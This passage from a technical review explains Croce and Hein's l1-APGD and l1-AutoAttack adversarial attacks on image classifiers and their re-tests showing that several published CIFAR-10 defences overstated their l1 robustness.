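4. At the same checkpoint it compares the new $t$ with the old one. If the new $t$ is at least 95% of the old, it divides $\eta$ by 1.5, but never goes below a tenth of the radius. If $t$ has fallen by more than that, it sets $\eta$ back to the full radius and restarts from $x_{\max}$.

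Writing $k = t/d$ for the fraction of channels, and $m$ for the number of iterations between checkpoints, the two update rules are

$$k^{(i)} = \frac{\|x_{\max}^{(i-1)} - x\|_0}{1.5\,d}, \qquad \eta^{(i)} = \begin{cases} \max\{\eta^{(i-m)}/1.5,\ \varepsilon/10\} & \text{if } k^{(i)}/k^{(i-m)} \ge 0.95, \\ \varepsilon & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the best image at the first checkpoint differs from the original in 600 channels. The new $t$ is 400, which is below 95% of 614, so the step length stays at 12 and each channel now moves by 0.03. If the best image at the next checkpoint differs in 590 channels, the new $t$ is 393. This is 98% of 400, above the 95% threshold, so the step length drops to 8.

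Early steps spread small changes across many channels and quickly cover a lot of S. The projection then shrinks every change by $\lambda$ and removes the smallest ones, so the best image tends to differ from the original in fewer channels, and the next steps change fewer channels too. While that number is falling, long steps make sense because steps that change fewer channels reach parts of S that earlier steps didn't. Once it levels off, the search is probably close to its final pattern and needs shorter steps to refine it. Although the rules don't use the theoretical optimum, the average number of channels changed per step ended up on the order of twice the radius. The exact value varied between models.

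The original APGD, which Croce and Hein designed in 2020 for l∞ and l2, halved the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps had raised the loss, or if the best loss had stalled since the last checkpoint and the step size hadn't just changed. It also added some momentum from the previous step. The l1 version drops the momentum and adjusts the step size based on the number of changed channels.

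The full attack also starts its search in a larger ball. The images with the highest loss probably lie on low-dimensional faces of S, where only a few channels differ from the original, and a search that stays inside S may need many iterations to find them. In a larger ball the same images are interior points, which are easier to reach. So l1-APGD spends the first 30% of its iterations at three times the radius, the next 30% at twice the radius, and the last 40% at the radius itself, projecting onto the smaller set each time the radius shrinks. At a radius of 12 with 100 iterations, that means 30 iterations at 36, 30 at 24 and 40 at 12. The images from the first 60 iterations may exceed the limit, so they don't count as attacks and only supply a starting point for the last 40.

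The user sets only the number of iterations for l1-APGD. In Croce and Hein's timing test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, l1-APGD took 27 seconds for 100 iterations, about two seconds more than SLIDE.

### Which changes made the attack stronger

Croce and Hein tested the effect of the projection by running four attacks on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, once with the exact projection and once with clipping. The attacks were SLIDE, the attack by Maini and colleagues, and l1-APGD with and without the larger radii. One classifier was trained against l1 attacks and the other against l2 attacks. The exact projection raised the loss and lowered robust accuracy in almost every case, with larger effects on the l2-trained classifier. It improved l1-APGD a lot and the two older attacks only slightly. Both versions of l1-APGD outperformed the older attacks, and the version with the larger radii was stronger.

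The projection alone doesn't explain why SLIDE was weak, so most of the gap must come from how l1-APGD chooses its steps. The projection matters more for l1-APGD than for SLIDE, presumably because l1-APGD's steps can be much longer. A step with a total length of 12 across 50 channels moves each channel by 0.24, which puts many of them outside the box.

The choice of attack mattered more than the number of iterations. On the same two classifiers, the single-radius version of l1-APGD reached a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy with 25 iterations than the older attacks with 100, which tended to level off early. When given more iterations, l1-APGD increased the loss more slowly at first, because its early, wide-ranging phase lasts longer, but reached a higher loss by the end.

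Perhaps SLIDE simply had the wrong setting. To check this, Croce and Hein ran it on 12 classifiers with five different numbers of channels per step, using 100 iterations each time. The results for five of the classifiers show the range (robust accuracy in %, at a radius of 12):

| Classifier | SLIDE, 3 channels | 9 | 31 (default) | 92 | 307 | l1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with l1-APGD | 74.5 | 70.1 | 66.6 | 64.4 | 65.7 | 61.3 |
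| Maini and colleagues, average over norms | 71.7 | 64.4 | 53.8 | 51.8 | 64.7 | 50.4 |
| Trained against l2 attacks | 60.9 | 53.0 | 48.8 | 59.3 | 74.1 | 37.1 |
| Trained against l∞ attacks | 34.0 | 23.6 | 14.2 | 17.0 | 59.4 | 8.0 |
| Heavily masked gradients | 28.2 | 30.1 | 33.3 | 36.1 | 45.4 | 41.4 |

Of the five settings, the default was best on eight classifiers, 92 channels on three, and 3 channels on one. A poor choice could hide most of a model's weakness. Against the l∞-trained classifier in the table, the figure ranged from 14.2% to 59.4% depending on the setting alone.

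l1-APGD beat the best of the five settings on 11 of the 12 classifiers, and the exception was the one with heavily masked gradients. The margin depended on how the classifier was trained. On the seven l2- and l∞-trained models where it won, l1-APGD's figure was 4.9 to 11.7 points lower than the best SLIDE figure. On the four models whose training included l1 attacks, it was only 1.4 to 3.1 points lower. Tuning would have removed a good part of SLIDE's disadvantage there. For the model by Maini and colleagues in the table, moving from 31 to 92 channels closes 2.0 of the 3.4 points between SLIDE and l1-APGD.

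The same pattern holds against the other gradient-based attacks. With one run of 100 iterations (nine times as many for EAD), l1-APGD gave the lowest robust accuracy on the same 11 classifiers. The gap to the next-best attack was smaller on the four l1-trained models (0.5 to 1.4 points) than on the seven trained for other norms (3.8 to 5.3 points). l1-APGD was also the strongest attack at a radius of 16 on the four most robust models, and on two CIFAR-100 and two ImageNet classifiers.

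### The four parts of l1-AutoAttack

l1-AutoAttack follows the design of AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein ran on l∞ and l2 defences in 2020:

| Part | Information used | Runs per image | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1-APGD with cross-entropy loss | gradients | 5 | 100 iterations |
| l1-APGD with targeted DLR loss | gradients | 5 | 100 iterations |
| Targeted FAB | gradients | 9 | 100 iterations |
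| l1-Square Attack | scores only | 1 | 5,000 queries |

An image counts as robust only if all four parts fail on it. Running all four in full takes 1,900 backward passes and about 7,350 forward passes per image. The tester has nothing to tune, which removes a common cause of weak attacks.

**The two losses.** Cross-entropy can produce gradients of zero when a classifier's scores are very large. An obvious alternative is to use the raw scores and maximise the highest wrong score minus the correct one. That avoids the rounding problem in its usual form, but multiplying all the scores by a constant still multiplies this loss, so extreme scaling could in principle cause trouble again. The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, divides the scale out. Write $q_y$ for the score of the correct label and $q_{(1)} \ge q_{(2)} \ge \dots$ for all the scores in order. Then

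$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{q_y - \max_{i \ne y} q_i}{q_{(1)} - q_{(3)}} .$$

If the scores are 10, 8, 5 and 3, with 10 for the correct label, the DLR loss is $-(10-8)/(10-5) = -0.4$. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.4. The loss is positive only when a wrong label has the highest score, which means the classifier misclassifies the image.

l1-AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at one chosen wrong label $t$:

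$$\text{Targeted DLR} = -\frac{q_y - q_t}{q_{(1)} - \tfrac12\,(q_{(3)} + q_{(4)})} .$$

The original denominator doesn't work when $t$ is the label in third place. If $t$ is the label with score 5, that denominator equals the numerator, so the loss stays at −1 however the attacker changes the image. With the new denominator, the loss is $-5/6$ and can change with the image.

The evidence for these choices comes from the 2020 tests, which covered l∞ and l2. On one published l∞ defence, Croce and Hein measured 89.5% robust accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the targeted DLR loss. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classifiers, the targeted attack gave lower robust accuracy than the untargeted DLR attack in 35 of 36 cases, by more than 12 points in one. The targeted attack had nine runs in that comparison and the untargeted one had five, so some of the gain may come from the extra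 runs. In the l1 version, the targeted attack makes five runs, so on CIFAR-10 it can aim at no more than five of the nine wrong labels.

The choice of loss has mattered less for l1 so far. On the 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers, the two losses gave robust accuracies within 2.2 points of each other, though they often succeeded on different images. On the classifier trained with l1-APGD, robust accuracy was 60.8% with either loss alone and 60.3% with both.

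**Targeted FAB.** FAB already had an l1 version that takes account of the box, so it needed no changes. If its flat approximation of the boundary between two labels doesn't intersect the box, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* uses the corner of the box closest to the approximation. The untargeted version has to approximate the boundary with every other label, so the compute it needs grows with the number of labels and becomes impractical on ImageNet. The targeted version handles one wrong label per run, and l1-AutoAttack runs it for the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.

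l1-Square Attack, the last part of l1-AutoAttack, uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. It is a random search that tries changes in square patches at random positions and keeps a change only if it brings the classifier closer to a mistake. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for l2 and l∞.

The l1 version adapts the l2 version to measure perturbation size in the l1 norm. At each query, it picks two square windows at random. It erases the current perturbation in one and uses the freed budget, plus any unused budget, for a new pattern in the other. It keeps the new perturbation if this reduces the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label. The windows get smaller as the search continues.

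The original attack puts each proposal on the surface of the ball and then clips it to the box. Croce and Hein found that this worked poorly for l1, which they attribute to the complicated shape of S. Their version multiplies the whole perturbation by 3 and then applies the exact projection. Tripling the perturbation first affects the result because the projection subtracts the same amount from the size of each change, rather than shrinking all changes in proportion.

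Suppose four channels have changed by 0.3, 0.2, 0.07 and 0.03, the budget is 0.6, and each channel can change by up to 0.5. Tripling the changes gives 0.9, 0.6, 0.21 and 0.09. The projection then subtracts 0.45 from each and sets negative results to zero, which leaves 0.45, 0.15, 0 and 0. The total is still 0.6, but it is now concentrated in two channels. The search therefore produces the concentrated perturbations typical of l1 attacks, and doesn't lose budget at the edge of the box.

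l1-Square Attack beat the two earlier black-box options on all 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers. Its figures were 7.9 to 29.6 points below those of the Pointwise Attack. On ordinary models it is still much weaker than the gradient-based parts. It left 71.8% on the classifier trained with l1-APGD, 11 points more than either loss did.

Adding FAB and Square Attack to l1-APGD rarely changes the measured robust accuracy much. On 11 of the 12 classifiers, adding them to the ten l1-APGD runs broke at most three more images out of 1,000, and on the four l1-trained models it broke none. On the twelfth classifier, which has heavily masked gradients, they lowered robust accuracy from 27.2% to 16.9%. l1-AutoAttack includes them for the rare model on which l1-APGD fails.

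## Classifiers trained against several norms at once

A classifier trained to resist one norm may have little protection against another. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against l∞ attacks. It kept 50.7% accuracy at an l∞ radius of 0.03, but only 16.0% at an l1 radius of 12. Real attackers can choose whichever norm works best, so several groups began training against l∞, l2 and l1 attacks together. In symbols, they wanted to solve

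$$\min_\theta \sum_i \ \max_{\delta \,\in\, \Delta_\infty \cup \Delta_2 \cup \Delta_1} L(\theta;\, x_i + \delta,\, y_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters and $\Delta_p$ for the perturbations that the limit on norm $p$ permits.

These classifiers also had the highest reported l1 robustness before 2021. Training against l1 attacks alone had worked poorly, and Croce and Hein point out that both groups who had tried it got their highest l1 robustness from training against several norms. Croce and Hein re-tested three of these classifiers, two by Maini and colleagues and one by Madaan, Shin and Hwang.

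### AVG and MSD

The simplest approach is to run a separate attack for each norm. For every training image, AVG runs one PGD attack in each of the three balls, adds up the losses on the three attacked images, and updates the classifier to reduce the total. A variant called MAX runs the same three attacks but trains only on the attacked image with the highest loss. Tramèr and Boneh proposed both strategies in 2019.

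Maini and colleagues objected that each of these attacks ignores the other two balls. Their own method, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds a single perturbation and reconsiders the norm at every step:

1. Start from a perturbation $\delta$ of zero and compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Use the gradient to take three different steps from the same $\delta$, one suited to each norm.
3. Project each result onto the ball for its norm, which gives three candidates.
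4. Keep the candidate with the highest loss as the new $\delta$, and repeat.

With $v_p$ for the step in norm $p$ and $P_p$ for the projection, one round is

$$\delta_p = P_p\big(\delta^{(t)} + v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big) \ \text{ for } p \in \{\infty, 2, 1\}, \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \arg\max_{\delta_p} L(x + \delta_p).$$

The search can switch between balls, but switching can undo much of its progress. If $\delta$ has changed all 3,072 channels by 0.03, its l1 norm is about 92. To produce an l1 candidate, the projection has to reduce this norm to 12, which leaves most channels with a change of about 0.004.

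MSD takes 50 steps per training image on CIFAR-10, while AVG takes 140 (40 for l∞ and 50 each for l2 and l1). Maini and colleagues also had to adjust AVG to balance the norms. They got its best results by training with an l2 radius of 0.3, although they tested it at 0.5. With MSD, they could train at the same radii they tested and instead adjust the step length for each norm.

### Learned noise

Three attacks per image make training slow. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Robustness against Multiple Perturbations*, used one attack at a time and added noise from a second, small neural network, the generator. Their method processes each batch of training images as follows:

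1. It picks one of the three norms at random and attacks the whole batch in that norm.
2. The generator receives the attacked images together with random numbers and outputs a noise pattern for each image. The method adds this noise to the attacked images, which gives it a third version of each image besides the clean and attacked ones.
3. The classifier takes a training step on the attacked and noisy images. The loss includes a penalty for giving different predictions on the clean, attacked and noisy versions of the same image.
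4. The method then rehearses some further training to find out whether the noise helps. Starting from the current classifier, it takes two training steps on noisy images and one on attacked images, and measures the resulting loss on the attacked images. It adjusts the generator to reduce that loss.

The penalty in step 3 is a Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the classifier assigns label probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ to the three versions, and $\bar p$ is their average, the penalty is

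$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac13 \sum_{j=1}^{3} \text{KL}(p_j \,\|\, \bar p),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The penalty is zero when all three predictions agree.

Step 4 is an example of meta-learning, in which one system learns from how its output affects the training of another. If $\theta'$ denotes the classifier's parameters after the rehearsal, they depend on the generator's parameters $\phi$, because $\phi$ determined the noise. The update is

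$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \alpha \, \nabla_\phi L(\theta'(\phi);\, x^{\text{adv}}, y),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $x^{\text{adv}}$ the attacked image.

In an early version of the paper, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 5.95 hours with AVG, 2.05 hours with one random attack per batch, and 2.95 hours with the generator added. The generator helped mostly against l∞ attacks, raising accuracy from 41.6% to 47.1%, while accuracy against l1 attacks rose only from 59.9% to 60.8%. These accuracies are averages over several attacks, so they are higher than the accuracy against the strongest attack.

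### The original l1 tests

Maini and colleagues ran their l1 PGD, the Pointwise Attack and salt-and-pepper noise on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at an l1 radius of 12, with ten restarts each.

| Robust accuracy at ε = 12 (%) | AVG | MSD |
|---|---|---|
| l1 PGD | 54.0 | 53.4 |
| Pointwise Attack | 77.0 | 69.7 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 80.7 | 73.9 |
| All three (the published l1 figure) | 54.0 | 53.0 |

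The two noise-based attacks didn't lower AVG's figure, and they lowered MSD's by only four images in 1,000. Both published figures therefore depend almost entirely on a single attack. The same attack produced the l1 examples used to train AVG and supplied the l1 step in MSD.

The same attacks had been much more useful on MNIST, where the AVG classifier kept 66.5% accuracy against l1 PGD at a radius of 10 but only 45.4% against the Pointwise Attack, a sign of gradient masking. Maini and colleagues also knew how much the choice of test matters. Their MSD classifier for MNIST had 65.0% l1 robust accuracy in their own test, but 74.8% in one modelled on Tramèr and Boneh's, without restarts.

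The final version of the paper by Madaan and colleagues also lists several l1 attacks, and again one kind, PGD, determines the combined result. At a radius of 2000/255 (about 7.84), their classifier's accuracy was 65.4% against l1 PGD with 100 steps, 65.5% against another version of PGD, 76.7% against salt-and-pepper noise and 79.3% against EAD. The combined accuracy was 65.4%.

EAD shouldn't be that much weaker than PGD. Tramèr and Boneh had found it about as strong as SLIDE, and Croce and Hein found the same on an earlier classifier by Madaan and colleagues. The gap was even larger on the l∞-trained classifier that Madaan and colleagues used for comparison, with 26.4% accuracy against PGD and 72.9% against EAD. Madaan and colleagues probably ran EAD with unsuitable settings. For example, EAD may have kept the successful image with the lowest elastic-net penalty instead of the lowest l1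 norm.

### The re-test at radius 12

Croce and Hein ran l1-AutoAttack and the older attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Where they did both a short and a longer run of an attack, the table shows both. The short runs use 100 iterations (900 for EAD). The longer runs use ten restarts for SLIDE and the boundary attack, ten times as many iterations for EAD and ALMA, and, for l1-APGD, the ten runs from l1-AutoAttack.

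| Robust accuracy at ε = 12 (%) | AVG | MSD | Madaan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Figure originally reported** | 54.0 | 53.0 | 55.0 |
| SLIDE, short / long | 53.8 / 52.3 | 53.2 / 51.7 | 56.1 / 55.1 |
| EAD, short / long | 51.8 / 50.0 | 51.6 / 50.1 | 55.3 / 54.5 |
| ALMA, short / long | 54.2 / 49.7 | 55.4 / 49.8 | 58.1 / 54.3 |
| Boundary attack, short / long | 52.1 / 49.0 | 50.7 / 47.7 | 55.2 / 51.9 |
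| FAB, short | 61.8 | 54.6 | 56.8 |
| Pointwise Attack | 77.4 | 72.7 | 73.1 |
| l1-Square Attack | 68.4 | 63.5 | 62.8 |
| l1-APGD, short / long | 50.4 / 46.8 | 49.7 / 46.5 | 54.7 / 51.9 |
| **l1-AutoAttack** | 46.8 | 46.5 | 51.9 |

In the re-test, AVG scored 7.2 points below its published figure, MSD 6.5 and the classifier by Madaan and colleagues 3.1. These differences only approximate the overestimate, because the original papers and the re-test may have used different images. MSD's clean accuracy, for example, was 81.1% in the original paper and 82.1% in the re-test. If the two results came from separate samples of 1,000 images, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. The drops for AVG and MSD are about three times that, but the 3.1-point drop could be due to chance.

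SLIDE and l1-AutoAttack ran on the same classifiers and images, which removes this doubt. Even with ten restarts, SLIDE overestimated the robustness of all three classifiers, including the one whose published figure fell the least. SLIDE's figures were too high by at least 5.5 points for AVG, 5.2 for MSD and 3.2 for the classifier by Madaan and colleagues.

Repeating SLIDE, the older attack, would not have closed much of the gap. On MSD, one run of SLIDE gave 53.2%, almost exactly the published figure, and ten restarts lowered that to 51.7%, closing 1.5 of the 6.7 points between a single SLIDE run and l1-AutoAttack. One run of l1-APGD gave 49.7%, already lower than SLIDE with ten restarts. Repeating l1-APGD lowered the figure by another 3.2 points to 46.5%, a larger drop than repeating SLIDE produced, although part of it may come from the second loss.

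The boundary attack, which had existed since 2019, would have closed most of the gap. With ten restarts, it lowered MSD's figure to 47.7%, 1.2 points above l1-AutoAttack's. It came within 2.2 points of l1-AutoAttack on AVG and matched it on the classifier by Madaan and colleagues. The attack's default of one long run would have been weaker. Madaan and colleagues used the attack in the final version of their paper for l∞ and l2, but not for l1.

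Croce and Hein also combined five older attacks (EAD, ALMA, SLIDE, the boundary attack and the Pointwise Attack). The results were 47.3% for AVG, 46.8% for MSD and 51.8% for the classifier by Madaan and colleagues, all within half a point of l1-AutoAttack. This agreement between two sets of attacks with quite different methods makes the lower figures more credible. It also suggests that the original tests went wrong mainly in their choice of attacks.

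All three classifiers are still usefully robust. About half of the test images survived every attack, whereas the classifier that Maini and colleagues trained against l1 attacks alone had only 7.9% robust accuracy in their own tests. Croce and Hein suspect that training with standard l1 PGD fails because its perturbations all change a similar number of channels, so training leaves out much of the permitted set. Training against l2 and l∞ attacks as well adds perturbations that change many more channels, which may be why the three classifiers avoided that failure.

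### Which radius does 55.0% belong to?

Madaan and colleagues give the l1 radius for their tests as 2000/255, the value Tramèr and Boneh had used. An early version of their paper rounds it to 8. But Croce and Hein note that Madaan and colleagues told them privately that the 55.0% figure is for a radius of 12.

The re-test supports this. Croce and Hein repeated the longer tests at a radius of 8:

| Robust accuracy at ε = 8 (%) | AVG | MSD | Madaan and colleagues |
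|---|---|---|---|
| SLIDE | 63.1 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| EAD | 62.9 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| ALMA | 63.1 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
| Boundary attack | 62.4 | 58.6 | 60.6 |
| l1-APGD, both losses | 60.3 | 58.3 | 60.7 |
| Five older attacks combined | 61.3 | 58.2 | 60.6 |
| **l1-AutoAttack** | 60.3 | 58.2 | 60.6 |

Every perturbation within a radius of 7.84 is also within a radius of 8, so true robust accuracy can't be higher at 8 than at 7.84. Against l1-AutoAttack at a radius of 8, robust accuracy was 60.6%. If the reported 55.0% were the result at 7.84, the original attacks would have broken many more images than l1-AutoAttack did with a slightly larger budget. They were too weak for that to be plausible. At a radius of 12, SLIDE with ten restarts gave 55.1%, almost exactly the reported figure.

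The mistake reverses the conclusion. The correct comparison is between 55.0% and 51.9%, which shows that the paper overstated the classifier's robustness. Someone who trusted the printed radius would compare 55.0% with 60.6% instead and decide that the paper had understated it by more than five points.

Croce and Hein did not test the classifier behind the 65.4% in the final version. It is a WideResNet 28-10, which is larger than the network they tested and has 84.9% clean accuracy rather than 82.0%. Madaan and colleagues also report 73.8% for a version trained with extra unlabelled images. Both figures are probably too high, because they come from the attacks described above, the strongest of which was l1 PGD, but the re-test can't be used to estimate by how much.

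The overestimate also depends on the radius. SLIDE's figures were 2.1 to 3.4 points above l1-AutoAttack's at radius 8 and 3.2 to 5.5 points above at radius 12. The differences between classifiers change with the radius too. AVG and the classifier by Madaan and colleagues are 0.3 points apart at radius 8, or three images in 1,000, and 5.1 points apart at radius 12.

### Shorter training and combined figures

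AVG and MSD took 50 passes through the training data on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein's *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) introduces E-AT, which takes a classifier that already resists one norm and trains it a little further against several. Three passes of E-AT made a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 competitive with classifiers fully trained against several norms. E-AT also outperformed picking one attack at random for each batch, with roughly the same amount of computation.

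Training that started from a classifier already resistant to l∞ attacks gave the best combined robustness, because l∞ was the hardest of the three norms. Starting from an ordinarily trained classifier led to much lower clean accuracy and combined robustness. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) continues this work on resisting several norms at once.

Research on robustness to several norms usually emphasises the combined figure, in which an image counts as robust only if every attack in every norm fails. This figure can hide an error in the l1 result. For AVG, Maini and colleagues reported 42.5% for l∞, 65.0% for l2, 54.0% for l1 and 40.6% for all three together. The l1 figure can fall to 46.8% without contradicting the combined figure, because l∞ attacks had already broken most of the images that the combined figure excludes.

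MSD was more evenly balanced, with 48.0% for l∞, 64.3% for l2, 53.0% for l1 and 47.0% combined. An image counts toward the combined figure only if the classifier resists attacks in all three norms, so the 46.5% from l1-AutoAttack is an upper limit on that figure for the re-tested images. The true combined figure is probably lower, since l∞ attacks are likely to succeed on some of the images where l1-AutoAttack fails.

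## Classifiers credited with l1 robustness they were not trained for

If training against l∞ attacks alone also protected a classifier from l1 attacks, much of the extra work of training against several norms would be unnecessary. Two papers from 2020 reported such protection on CIFAR-10, with l1 robust accuracies of 81.18% and 59.63% at a radius of 12 for classifiers trained without l1 attacks. Both figures were higher than the 53% to 55% published for classifiers trained against all three norms.

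Training a classifier against l∞ or l2 perturbations guarantees little l1 robustness. Even perfect l∞ training at the usual limit of 8/255 would guarantee robustness only up to an l1 radius of 8/255, because a larger l1 perturbation can exceed the l∞ limit by changing a single color channel of one pixel. Perfect l2 training at a radius of 0.5 would likewise guarantee only an l1 radius of 0.5. Any protection at an l1 radius of 12 goes beyond these guarantees, and only experiments can show how much there is.

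### Two contrastive-learning defences

Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) introduced a defence called Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL) in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*. Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. It makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or shifting its colours. The network learns to give the two copies similar representations, which are lists of numbers, and to give different images dissimilar ones. A final layer, trained with labels, then classifies the images from these representations.

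RoCL adds an attack to this process. For each image, seven steps of PGD within the l∞ limit of 8/255 alter one copy so that the network confuses it with other images. The attack needs no labels because it targets the image's identity instead of its class. The network then learns to represent the attacked copy and the two ordinary copies alike. If $z$ is the representation of one copy, $P$ the representations that should match it and $N$ those of other images, the loss is

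$$L = -\log \frac{\sum_{p \in P} e^{\,\text{sim}(z,p)/\tau}}{\sum_{p \in P} e^{\,\text{sim}(z,p)/\tau} + \sum_{n \in N} e^{\,\text{sim}(z,n)/\tau}},$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, and $\tau$ is a constant that Kim and colleagues set to 0.5. With one matching copy at a similarity of 0.9 and one other image at 0.1, the loss is 0.18. An attack that changes these similarities to 0.2 and 0.8 raises the loss to 1.46.

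The ResNet-18 that scored 81.18% went through a second stage of training, which used labels and ordinary l∞ attacks and kept the contrastive loss. Its clean accuracy was 91.34%. Kim and colleagues described l1 and l2 attacks as "unseen" and took their results as a sign that consistent representations protect against attacks in general.

Xu and Yang (2020), in *Adversarial Momentum-Contrastive Pre-Training*, developed a related method called AMOC. RoCL compares each image only with others in the same batch of 512. AMOC also keeps representations from earlier batches, in two memory banks of 32,768 entries each, one for clean images and one for attacked images. A second copy of the network computes the stored representations. Its parameters $\theta_k$ follow those of the main network, $\theta_q$, very slowly:

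$$\theta_k \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_k + 0.001\,\theta_q .$$

The slow update keeps older entries comparable with newer ones. After this stage, Xu and Yang trained the whole network for 40 passes through the data, using labels and l∞ attacks. The version that Croce and Hein cite had 83.20% clean accuracy and 59.63% l1 robust accuracy. Xu and Yang's main claim was about l∞ robustness, and the l1 result was secondary.

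### How the two papers tested l1 robustness

Both papers used a single l1 attack, PGD, and left out details that matter.

| | RoCL | AMOC |
|---|---|---|
| Published l1 figure | 81.18% | 59.63% |
| Attack | PGD | PGD |
| Radius | 12 | 12 |
| Steps | probably 20 | 50 |
| Total length of each step | not stated | 1.2 |
| Channels changed per step | not stated | not stated |
| Attack software | not named | not named |

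Kim and colleagues list tests with 20, 40 and 100 steps. Their main l∞ result for RoCL matches the 20-step test, so the l1 results beside it probably used 20 steps too. On the official code page, Kim, Tack and Hwang list the required packages, and none is an attack library. Xu and Yang include Foolbox in their references but don't connect it with any of their attacks.

Xu and Yang tested l∞ robustness much more thoroughly, using AutoAttack, which did not yet have an l1 version. AutoAttack left the same AMOC classifier with 47.71% accuracy, about five points less than PGD did.

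Several results in the RoCL paper suggest that its l1 attack was weak. An undefended ResNet-18 kept 15.56% accuracy at a radius of 12, and a network trained by contrastive learning with no attacks kept 25.76%. EAD had broken an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with perturbations whose l1 norm averaged only 6.1, even when it had to produce a particular wrong label. Increasing the radius from 7.84 to 12 also reduced the best RoCL classifier's accuracy only from 83.08% to 81.18%.

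The l2 results make the 81.18% even harder to believe. At an l2 radius of 0.25, the same classifier had 70.75% accuracy. A perturbation of that size has an l1 norm of at most $0.25\sqrt{3072} \approx 13.9$, reached when it changes all 3,072 channels equally. If the changes follow a bell curve, the l1 norm is about 11. The l2 attack therefore broke about ten percentage points more images than the l1 attack, with perturbations that either satisfied the l1 limit or exceeded it by at most 16%. A stronger l1 attack should have broken at least most of those images too.

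The new results also conflicted with earlier l1 results. Kim and colleagues measured 55.74% accuracy at a radius of 12 for an ordinary l∞-trained classifier, while Maini and colleagues had found 16.0% for theirs. The two classifiers weren't identical, but a difference of nearly 40 points for the same kind of training should have prompted a test with a second attack.

### The re-test of RoCL and AMOC

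Croce and Hein ran the attacks from their other re-tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, again with short and long runs.

| Robust accuracy at ε = 12 (%) | RoCL (retrained) | AMOC |
|---|---|---|
| **Figure originally reported** | 81.18 | 59.63 |
| SLIDE, short / long | 25.1 / 19.9 | 18.2 / 13.9 |
| EAD, short / long | 26.7 / 24.4 | 20.1 / 18.1 |
| ALMA, short / long | 31.8 / 22.9 | 24.0 / 14.5 |
| Boundary attack, short / long | 23.8 / 15.7 | 14.7 / 7.8 |
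| l1-APGD, short / long | 18.9 / 15.4 | 10.9 / 7.7 |
| Five older attacks combined | 15.1 | 6.9 |
| **l1-AutoAttack** | 15.1 | 7.6 |

For RoCL, the difference between the published figure and the l1-AutoAttack result is 66.1 points. A single run of SLIDE, an attack from 2019, accounts for 56.1 of those points, and l1-AutoAttack accounts for the other 10.0. For AMOC, the difference is 52.0 points, of which a single run of SLIDE accounts for 41.4 and l1-AutoAttack for 10.6. With ten restarts of SLIDE, l1-AutoAttack adds only 4.8 points for RoCL and 6.3 for AMOC.

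Together, the older attacks matched l1-AutoAttack on RoCL and made AMOC misclassify seven more images out of 1,000 than it did. The boundary attack, also from 2019, came within 0.6 points of l1-AutoAttack on both classifiers when it had ten restarts. The older attacks alone would therefore have lowered the published figures sharply.

By contrast, one run of SLIDE had roughly reproduced the published figures for the classifiers trained against several norms. Papers in both groups overestimated l1 robustness, but the RoCL and AMOC papers did so because their attacks were weaker than even the standard one at the time.

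Some of the 66.1-point difference for RoCL may come from a difference between the models rather than the tests. Kim and colleagues told Croce and Hein that they couldn't share the original models for privacy reasons, so Croce and Hein trained new ones with the official code. They reproduced the clean accuracy and the l∞ robust accuracy of two simpler versions of RoCL. For the version with the 81.18% figure, they matched the l∞ robust accuracy, but the clean accuracy was 81.9% instead of 91.34%. A classifier with 81.9% clean accuracy could reach 81.18% robust accuracy only if almost no attack succeeded.

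It probably isn't a large part. Croce and Hein chose this version because it was the most robust against l1 attacks. If they judged this by their own tests, the two versions they did reproduce scored even lower in those tests, although Kim and colleagues had reported 76.17% and 75.05% for them. The published 81.18% was also an outlier in its own paper, where the same training gave the larger ResNet-50 only 64.56% l1 robust accuracy and 84.67% clean accuracy.

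The AMOC result is easier to interpret because Xu and Yang published their trained model. Its clean accuracy in the re-test was 83.8%, close to the reported 83.20%.

### Why l∞ training can look like l1 protection

The number of channels that an l1 attack changes may explain much of the AMOC figure. If an attacker spreads a budget of 12 evenly over 383 or more channels, each changes by less than 8/255. The perturbation is then within the l∞ limit, and the classifier was trained to resist such perturbations. Such an attack mostly repeats the l∞ test with a smaller set of perturbations.

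Croce and Hein's experiments with SLIDE support this explanation. SLIDE reduced AMOC's accuracy to 18.2% with the default of 31 channels per step, but only to 58.2% with 307, which is within 1.5 points of the published 59.63%. Successive steps can choose different channels, so the total number changed can be well above 307. Xu and Yang's steps were long enough, since 50 steps of length 1.2 add up to five times the radius. Their version of PGD therefore seems likely to have changed too many channels at once, though their paper doesn't give the information needed to confirm this.

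The same setting left the retrained RoCL classifier with 58.3% accuracy, so the setting alone can't explain 81.18%. The results at radii of 7.84 and 12 may differ so little because the attack's steps were too few or too short to use the extra budget. By comparison, the retrained classifier's accuracy under l1-AutoAttack fell from 30.1% at a radius of 8 to half that at 12.

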